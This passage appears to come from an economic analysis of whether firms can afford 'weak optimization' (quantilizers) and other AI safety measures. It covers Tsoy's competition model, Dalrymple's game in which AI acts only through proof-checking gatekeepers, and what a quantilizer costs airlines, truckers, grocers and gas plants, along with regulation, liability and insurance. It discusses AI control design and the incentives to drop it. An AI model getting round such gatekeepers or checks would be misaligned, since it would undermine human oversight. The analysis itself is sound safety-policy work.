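Reliability can also be worth more than a cheaper plan. Suppose each crew schedule from a safer planner costs an airline $10,000 more than one from a rival system, but the rival's schedules sometimes collapse, and each collapse costs the airline $2 million for stranded crews and passengers. The safer planner breaks even if it prevents one collapse in every 200 schedules.

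But the rival can copy this kind of safety. Once airlines know which schedules collapse, the supplier of the hard optimizer can add a rule against them and let it search as hard as before. Weak optimization is meant for harms nobody has listed, and a buyer can't easily check whether it has prevented any. This reply therefore works better for refusals and reliability checks than for a quantilizer.

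Another reply is that a small safety tax can put a firm out of business only in an efficient market, and a few large, cautious companies may dominate the market for AI. That may give developers some slack, but it doesn't help their customers. For example, a trucker who rents an AI planner from a monopolist still has to underbid other truckers.

### A model in which competition raises safety spending

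*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to a formal answer to the fifth premise. Tsoy considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The model lowers their production costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The firm that uses the chatbot then suffers a damaged reputation or a fine.

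The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much further safety training to pay for and chooses how much to produce. Competition follows Cournot's model, except that the firms' products can differ somewhat. Call the useful amount of safety data behind a firm's AI K. In the simplest version of the model, a firm's cost per unit is:

**unit cost = a + b / K**

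Here a is the cost with perfect training, and b measures how expensive accidents are for the firm. Doubling K halves the avoidable accident cost. If a firm's profit falls by A for each extra dollar of unit cost, and a unit of safety data costs d, the firm does best by choosing:

**K = √(A × b / d)**

More competition leads each firm to buy more safety relative to the amount that would maximize the industry's combined profit. When one firm has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it takes customers from its rivals. Those customers add to its own profit but not to the industry's. With ten firms whose products are close substitutes (0.9 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm gains about 8.4 times as much from a lower unit cost as the industry does, so it buys almost three times that amount of safety. With two firms, each buys only 35 percent more than that amount.

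The earlier result about private cost differences also applies to accidents. If a firm bears the cost of the accidents it causes, a dollar lost to accidents hurts its competitive position as much as a dollar of wasted fuel.

But "more safety" here means more than the amount that maximizes industry profit, and a firm with many competitors may still buy little. Going from two firms to ten lowers K by 38 percent in the same example, because each firm sells less and gains less from a lower unit cost. The provider may also do too little safety training, since its fees capture only part of what the training is worth to its customers. Moving legal liability from the firms to the provider doesn't by itself change investment, because the provider raises its fees to cover the liability.

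### What identical firms hide

Tsoy's main model assumes that all firms have the same costs and the same exposure to accidents. They all choose the same K, so the model leaves out the situation that the argument from thin margins is about, in which a firm faces a less careful rival.

An appendix allows the firms to differ, so each firm's K depends on its own sales and accident costs. In the earlier ten-firm example, a firm with 1 percent higher costs sells 22 percent less. By Tsoy's formula, it would also buy about 12 percent less safety, because the benefit applies to fewer sales. A weak firm therefore becomes somewhat less safe even if nobody there decides to cut corners.

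Differences in exposure matter more. The owners of the airline worth $500 million can lose only a quarter of the damage from a $2 billion crash, so b is a quarter as large for them and K is half as large. Their total bill for safety training and accidents also halves. The less exposed airline is therefore less safe but cheaper to run, and competition rewards it for being cheaper. The fifth premise is false for an airline that pays for its own accidents, but largely true for one that leaves others to pay.

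The main model also assumes that no firm can use AI to drive another out of business. Tsoy informally discusses dropping this assumption. If a firm has to invest past some threshold to push a rival out, its incentive to invest jumps at that point, but a firm that leaves the market invests nothing. The overall effect depends on how the firms differ and is hard to predict.

Two other limits of Tsoy's model matter even more for weak optimization. The model covers ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Safety training in it also never makes the AI less useful, because the term a already accounts for any trade-off between safety and usefulness, so firms pay for data but don't accept worse plans. The model shows that competition can encourage precautions that reduce a firm's own costs, but not whether a firm would accept a 1 percent optimality gap to prevent a disaster it might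 not pay for.

### A game in which 5 percent is enough

ARIA, a British government research agency, once planned for safety measures that could sacrifice far more than 1 percent of AI's economic value. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check mathematical proofs that an AI's actions stay within agreed limits. He argued that the leading players could rationally agree to this approach if it kept more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI and made advanced AI safe to release fully in less than 15 years.

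His appendix models this as a game between two players. Each either commits to the safe design or races ahead with mainstream AI. An accident leaves both with nothing. A safe AI earns only a share α0 of what an unconstrained one would, but only for T years, after which the danger is over and the players get the full value. Money in the future counts for less, and the discount factor γ says how much less per year. At an interest rate of 5.33 percent, γ is 1/1.0533. If AI's full value would arrive at a steady rate forever, the share of it that the safe path keeps is:

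**α = α0 × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T**

The term γ^T is the share of today's total value that comes from the years after T. For α0 = 16.9 percent and T = 10, γ^T is 0.595, and α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66 percent, which matches Dalrymple's figure. A tax of 83 percent a year for ten years therefore reduces the total by only about a third.

Dalrymple argues that the least confident estimate of mainstream AI's accident risk is 50 percent. The table shows one player's expected payoff at that risk, where 1 is the value of winning the race with mainstream AI without an accident. In this simplified case, the safe design never fails, a cautious player always loses to a racing one, and the loser of a race gets nothing, though Dalrymple allows the loser to keep something.

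| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player is cautious | α | 0 |
| Player races | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If α is above 0.50, each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do, whether that is being cautious or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Between 0.25 and 0.50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual caution but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Below 0.25, both players prefer the race.

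| Scenario | Share kept each year (α0) | Years (T) | Total share kept (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How players saw the safe path in 2024 | 3% | 30 | 23% |
| How they would see it after a successful program | 6% | 13 | 54% |
| Reality after a successful program | 16.9% | 10 | 66% |
| No value at all during the wait | 0% | 14 | 48% |
| The 5 percent claim | 5% | 14 | 51% |

The scenarios in the first three rows are Dalrymple's. The last two rows show that the 5 percent raises α by less than 3 points over 14 years, just enough to cross the 50 percent line. Most of the value comes from the period after the wait.

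Soon after the thesis came out, one reader objected online that keeping 5 percent of the value (a safety tax of 95 percent) wouldn't be tempting enough to spread on its own and would probably need worldwide enforcement. The game only partly answers this objection. Players accept the tax to avoid even odds of disaster, so the 5 percent doesn't have to be tempting, but they have to believe the risk is that high. A player who thinks the accident risk is 10 percent expects a payoff of 0.90 from racing against a cautious rival, and with α0 at 5 percent, α exceeds 0.90 only if the wait is about two years. In Dalrymple's own sensitivity analysis, the game also becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low.

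ARIA has since stopped relying on such an agreement. The program's new director, Nora Ammann, writes in the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely" and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The program moved £18 million from training AI systems to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and now aims to make society more resilient. It still names electricity grids and supply chains as possible uses. A verified planner that beats a grid operator's current methods could be worth adopting even if an unconstrained AI would do better.

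### Why 99 percent may not be enough for a trucker

In Dalrymple's game, two players might accept 5 percent of AI's value for 14 years because the value that arrives after year T makes up for the wait. But a truckload carrier that plans 99 percent as well as its rivals could go bankrupt. The carrier's 1 percent is a share of its costs, which at a 1 percent profit margin equals 99 percent of its profit. If it uses a weak optimizer permanently, no later gains will make up for the loss.

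Losing is also worse for a carrier than for the players Dalrymple describes. Dalrymple assumes that the safe design shares its benefits widely, so a player who comes second with it still gets at least 99 percent of what the winner gets. In the spot freight market, the carrier with the second-best bid gets nothing.

The number of players makes the biggest difference. If one of Dalrymple's two players breaks the agreement, the full 50 percent risk of disaster returns, and that player faces it too. Suppose instead that 1,000 carriers use hard optimizers and together create a 50 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin them all. If each contributes equally to that risk, a carrier that switches to weak optimization on its own lowers its chance of ruin by 0.05 percentage points and gives up almost all its profit.

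An agreement among all 1,000 carriers would benefit them greatly. It would remove the whole 50 percent risk, and because every carrier would bear the extra cost, freight rates would rise to cover most of it. But each carrier could then gain by secretly going back to its hard optimizer. It would have lower costs than its 999 rivals and face only a 0.05 percent risk of ruin, or less if most of the damage fell on other road users or the public.

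## When weak optimization becomes commercially untenable

A carrier's decision whether to return to its hard optimizer depends on how much it would save and what it would lose. The margin formula can cover this decision with two additions.

Take a firm with operating margin m, so that costs use up 1 − m of each dollar of revenue. Its planner controls a share s of those costs, and its plans cost a fraction g more than its rivals' plans. The extra cost, as a share of revenue, is:

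**x = s × g × (1 − m)**

The gap g is the distance to what rivals actually achieve, which is usually smaller than the distance to the best possible plan. If the firm recovers a part ρ of the extra cost through higher prices, and the weaker system brings it benefits worth a share b of revenue, then:

**new margin = m − x × (1 − ρ) + b**

The benefits could be fewer failures, cheaper insurance or permission to operate. The formula holds sales volume constant, so it understates the damage to a firm that bears the cost alone and also loses customers.

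### Creditors, investors and the purchasing manager

Three groups of people could put an end to weak optimization at a firm, and each applies a different standard.

Creditors act when a firm can't pay them. An airline's buffer against falling short is roughly its net margin, which in IATA's June forecast is 2.0 percent on average but only 0.2 percent for African airlines. A firm that earns too little to cover its payments can use its cash reserves until they run out.

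Investors want a return at least equal to the cost of capital. The average airline would have to double its operating margin to provide that. It falls short with or without a weak optimizer, so this standard is of little use for judging which optimizer it can afford.

The purchasing manager needs much less reason to act. Suppose an airline with $10 billion of revenue and average costs uses 2 percent more fuel than its rivals because its planner optimizes weakly. A supplier offers a hard optimizer that would save $60 million a year. If the new system costs $50 million to install and lasts five years, switching costs $10 million a year and leaves the airline $50 million a year better off. The airline therefore has no more use for its weak optimizer, even though the extra fuel never put it in danger.

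A manager who looks only at the firm's own money will replace the weaker system whenever:

**x > b + yearly cost of switching**

Pass-through no longer matters, because fares depend on costs across the industry. If all airlines optimize weakly and fares rise to cover the added cost, an airline that switches back to stronger optimization still collects the higher fares.

The margin hardly matters here either. In dollars, the saving is s × g times the firm's costs, so a carrier with a 23 percent margin saves about as much per dollar of costs as one with a 1 percent margin. Thin margins matter because they limit the owners' ability to forgo the saving. Owners who care about safety can overrule the purchasing manager and give up the $60 million, provided the firm can still pay its creditors. They can't do so for long if the weak optimizer makes the carrier run at a loss.

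The manager's rule also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the hard optimizer adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. That is an expected loss of $100 million a year, more than the $60 million an airline saves by switching, so society is better off if the airline keeps the weak system. But if the airline is worth $5 billion, it can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore $5 million a year, and it still gains by switching.

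### Four firms with a 2 percent gap

The table applies the formula to four kinds of firm, each with a gap of 2 percent, no pass-through and no benefits. It includes three versions of the truckload carrier because the result depends heavily on what its planner controls.

| Firm and costs affected | Share of costs (s) | Extra cost (x) | Operating margin | Operating profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
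| Average airline, fuel | 31% | 0.60% | 4.1% → 3.5% | 15% |
| Truckload carrier, fuel | 21% | 0.41% | 1.0% → 0.6% | 41% |
| Truckload carrier, all costs of driving a mile | 67% | 1.33% | 1.0% → −0.3% | More than all |
| Truckload carrier, all costs | 100% | 1.98% | 1.0% → −1.0% | More than all |
| Grocer, distribution | 5% | 0.10% | 2.1% → 2.0% | 5% |
| Gas plant selling at $40, fuel | 84% | 1.60% | 5.0% → 3.4% | 32% |

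The average airline could still pay its creditors despite this gap, but African airlines as a group would fall into loss. The weak system would need to bring the $10 billion airline $60 million of benefits a year to pay for itself. That equals 2,400 avoided diversions at $25,000 each, which is probably more diversions than an airline of that size has.

The carrier is in a safer position than its 1 percent margin suggests. ATRI counts installment and lease payments on trucks as operating costs, so a carrier with a margin slightly above zero has already covered most of its equipment costs. It can survive the 2 percent gap if the planner affects only fuel. If the planner chooses routes and loads and the trucks drive 2 percent more miles for the same freight, the carrier loses money on every load.

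With $10 billion of sales, the grocer would save about $9.8 million a year by replacing its distribution planner, too little to cover a switching cost of $10 million a year. Weak optimization could cost it far more in other tasks. Markenson (2026) reports that nearly a third of surveyed food retailers use AI for work such as replenishment, pricing and analyzing customer data. If the weak optimizer decided what to buy and raised the cost of goods by 2 percent, the grocer would lose about two thirds of its profit, assuming goods made up 70 percent of its costs.

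A grocer's standing with its investors is also less secure than the 2.1 percent margin suggests. FMI (2025) put the average margin a year earlier at 1.7 percent, exactly what the grocer in the earlier example needs to satisfy its investors. In such a year, losing even 0.1 points of margin would leave it short of that requirement.

The formula does not account for the hours a gas plant stops running when its cost exceeds the market price. The plant's running cost is $38 per megawatt-hour, of which $32 is gas, so burning 2 percent more gas raises the cost to $38.64. Suppose the market price is $38.30 for 2,000 hours of the year and $40 for another 2,000. The efficient plant runs in all 4,000 hours and earns $4,600 per megawatt of capacity. The wasteful plant would lose money at $38.30, so it runs only in the $40 hours and earns $2,720, or 41 percent less.

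If the year also includes 500 hours of shortage in which the price is $60, both plants run in those hours and earn most of their year's profit, and the wasteful plant's total is only 14 percent lower. A plant at the edge of the market can therefore lose almost half its running hours to a small efficiency gap while its profit falls by much less than half. In a year without shortages, the gap might decide whether the plant stays open.

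### Which numbers change the verdict

The truckload carrier is close enough to failing that changing one number can keep it in business. The table shows how each change, made alone, affects its starting margin of 1.0 percent. The pass-through figure is the rough estimate of how much of their shared 2026 cost increase airlines recovered.

| | Fuel only | All costs of driving a mile | All costs |
|---|---|---|---|
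| 2% gap, no pass-through or benefits | 0.59% | −0.33% | −0.98% |
| Gap of 1% instead | 0.80% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 78% of the cost passed on | 0.91% | 0.71% | 0.56% |
| 10% off insurance premiums | 1.04% | 0.12% | −0.53% |

Each of the three changes is enough to turn the carrier's loss in the middle column into a profit, which matters to its creditors. Higher freight rates don't affect the purchasing manager's decision about whether to switch, and a smaller fuel gap changes it only if the remaining saving no longer covers the cost of switching. The insurance discount changes the decision only in the first column, where the fuel gap costs 0.96 cents a mile and 10 percent off a premium of 10.6 cents saves 1.06 cents.

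That comparison has stayed about the same since. Lockridge reports that premiums rose 6.4 percent and fuel costs 5.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

The insurer GEICO and Daimler Truck's finance arm offer truck owners up to 10 percent off insurance for sharing live data from their vehicles, according to Rosanes in *Trucking app routes data into underwriting for small fleets*. A discount of that size is therefore realistic, though not yet for weak optimization. A carrier would need 30 percent off to cover the cost of a planner that adds 2 percent to the miles driven.

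The other firms can tolerate a larger gap. The average airline would have to waste 6.6 percent of its fuel before its net profit disappeared, and the grocer's distribution would have to cost 43 percent more than its rivals' before its operating profit did. Their planning software is still at risk of being replaced, because someone will have offered the firm a better planner long before the gap gets that large.

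### A rule for every competitor

A rule that requires all airlines to accept the same 2 percent gap would raise ρ, the share of the cost they recover. If they recovered 78 percent, the average airline would lose 3 percent of its operating profit instead of 15 percent. This would address the concerns of creditors, and those of investors as far as any measure can.

Each airline could still save $60 million a year by cheating, so the rule also has to change what the purchasing manager can safely buy. If inspectors catch one cheating airline in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $600 million to deter cheating, which is more than the airline's entire operating profit of $412 million. Threatening to revoke its license works better in theory. An airline worth $5 billion that would lose everything if caught has reason to obey even if the yearly chance of being caught is only 1.2 percent. But the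 airline knows that a government may be unwilling to ground a carrier with 44 million passengers over a software setting.

It may be easier to inspect the few companies that sell planners than the hundreds of airlines that use them. Tsoy's model includes a minimum safety level for the AI provider and another for the firms that use its AI. Neither reduces total spending on safety. The rule for firms changes nothing if they already meet the standard. If it is too strict, it can make the AI unprofitable, so the firms stop using it. A rule that is too strict for the provider can drive it out of the market.

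Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but enforcement is the hard part here. A rule for suppliers fails if an airline can build its own hard optimizer around a downloadable model. If the rule applies to airlines instead, inspectors have to check the plans the system draws from as well as q.

### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses the cause of the problem by making the firm pay for harm to others. If the airline had to insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer charged it $100 million a year more for using a hard optimizer, the $60 million saving would not cover the extra premium. In the formula, b would be $100 million.

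Insurers have begun to charge different prices to insure machines that run on AI. Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to start selling insurance for AI robots in November 2026, with premiums about 20 percent above conventional industrial coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Some of that 20 percent covers extras, such as wages for workers who fill in for a broken robot, so it isn't purely a price for AI risk.

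The American insurer Lemonade, by contrast, cuts its rate per mile by about half while Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The discount began in Arizona in January, with Oregon to follow in February. With the owner's permission, Lemonade uses the car's data to tell which miles the system drove. An insurer could in principle read a planner's q in the same way and base its rates on that setting.

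Lemonade gives drivers a discount for using AI more because, according to its data, they have fewer losses when they do. An insurer has no reason to prefer a weak optimizer for its own sake. If hard optimizers produced fewer ordinary claims, perhaps because they were also better at avoiding ordinary accidents, they would get the discount.

The closest existing example for planning software is in trucking, where Corgi Insurance and Trucker Path have announced an insurance policy that sets its terms partly by how drivers plan their trips. More than 1.2 million drivers use Trucker Path's navigation app, which Rosanes describes as steering trucks around severe weather, road closures and areas with a lot of cargo theft. A carrier that always takes the cheapest route could presumably look riskier to Corgi before it has had an accident. Nobody has yet shown on a large scale that these planning choices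 lead to fewer claims.

Cautious carriers may also save less on insurance than their accident records would justify. In a separate study, ATRI (2026) found that liability premiums rose 18.6 percent between 2021 and 2024, while truck crash rates fell 2.6 percent. The carriers' own liability losses per mile rose 33.1 percent, which ATRI links to litigation. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's similar concern that lower injury rates from robotaxis may not reduce liability losses in American courts.

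A rise in everyone's premiums doesn't by itself make the remedy fail, because b depends on the difference between careful and careless carriers' premiums. *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?* (Lockridge, 2026) lists six technologies associated with lower liability losses in ATRI's data. Forward collision warning has the strongest association, although fleets that buy such equipment may also be better run in other ways.

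Large fleets pay many of their own claims, so they can benefit from caution before an insurer recognizes it. Fleets with more than 1,000 trucks spend 7.6 cents a mile on premiums, or 16.6 cents including claims and litigation. If a weak optimizer added 2 percent to their miles, at a cost of 3.1 cents a mile, it would have to cut that total by 19 percent to break even. That is a large reduction to expect from route planning, but a fleet could test it on its own records.

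No such test would work for rare disasters. Suppose the hard optimizer causes one per 1,000 airline-years. To see ten, an insurer would need 10,000 airline-years of data, which IATA's roughly 370 members would take 27 years to produce. Insurers already find it hard to price ordinary car crashes. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members charge differently for automated miles.

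Insurers that can't price a risk often refuse to cover it. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, now has three clauses that exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cites a lawyer who says insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most business clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered. The clauses probably apply to a planner built on a language model, but may not apply to a conventional route optimizer.

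An insurance exclusion gives a large airline a reason to be careful, because the airline then has to pay for its AI's accidents itself. It has the opposite effect on a carrier with few assets, which gains nothing from caution because it can go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to firms that can't pay damages. According to PYMNTS, 38 American states require it for self-driving vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Those amounts make sense for a car crash. But for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, a $5 million minimum adds only $5,000 to the insurer's expected claims, and no purchasing manager would give up $60 million to avoid that.

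### Customers who insist on the safer system

Customers could also pay for caution directly. On a 500-mile load that costs a carrier about $1,170, a cautious planner that adds 2 percent to the miles raises the cost by about $16, which a shipper could easily afford.

Some freight buyers recently gained a financial reason to care about safety. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in Montgomery v. Caribe that people can bring state negligence claims against freight brokers that hire unsafe carriers, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. A broker that arranges 100,000 such loads a year would pay about $1.6 million a year to have them all planned more cautiously. It would break even if this prevented one $10 million verdict about every six years.

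But a broker wants to be able to show a court that it chose its carriers carefully, and it can use crash records and inspection results for that, neither of which includes a carrier's q. A carrier could also run the weak optimizer for the brokers that ask for it and the hard one for everyone else, which would leave most of the danger in place.

Airline passengers are in an even weaker position. A 2 percent gap in fuel planning would cost them about $1.37 each if the airline passed on the full amount, but they cannot tell which planner their airline uses. Unless somebody inspects planners and publishes the results, an airline can claim to optimize weakly, charge the extra $1.37, and buy the hard optimizer anyway.

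### Weak optimization only where harm could be large

Google DeepMind objected that quantilizers weaken planning even where there is no danger. A firm could avoid much of the cost by using a weak optimizer only for decisions that could cause serious harm. Suppose these decisions account for a tenth of the $10 billion airline's fuel spending, for example on flights into storms or to airports with no alternative nearby. The yearly cost would fall from $60 million to $6 million, or 1.5 percent of operating profit. That is less than the $10 million a year it would cost to switch systems.

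The carrier benefits even more. If it used the weak planner for a tenth of its driving, such as winter mountain routes and trips with dangerous cargo, a 2 percent gap would cost it 0.31 cents a mile, averaged over all its miles. A 3 percent insurance discount would cover that, so even a manager who cares only about money would have a reason to keep the weak planner.

This remedy makes the biggest difference to the purchasing manager's decision, but it works only if the firm knows in advance which decisions are dangerous. Weak optimization is meant to protect against harms nobody has thought of, and those can occur in the nine tenths of decisions that looked harmless. They may even be more likely there, because the hard optimizer is still searching those decisions for savings that depend on something its designers forgot.

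The two parts also affect each other. An airline might let a hard optimizer assign aircraft to routes, which looks like a purely commercial decision, and use a quantilizer for crew schedules, where exhausted pilots are an obvious danger. If the hard optimizer leaves 35 minutes between flights all day, the quantilizer can only choose among tight crew schedules.
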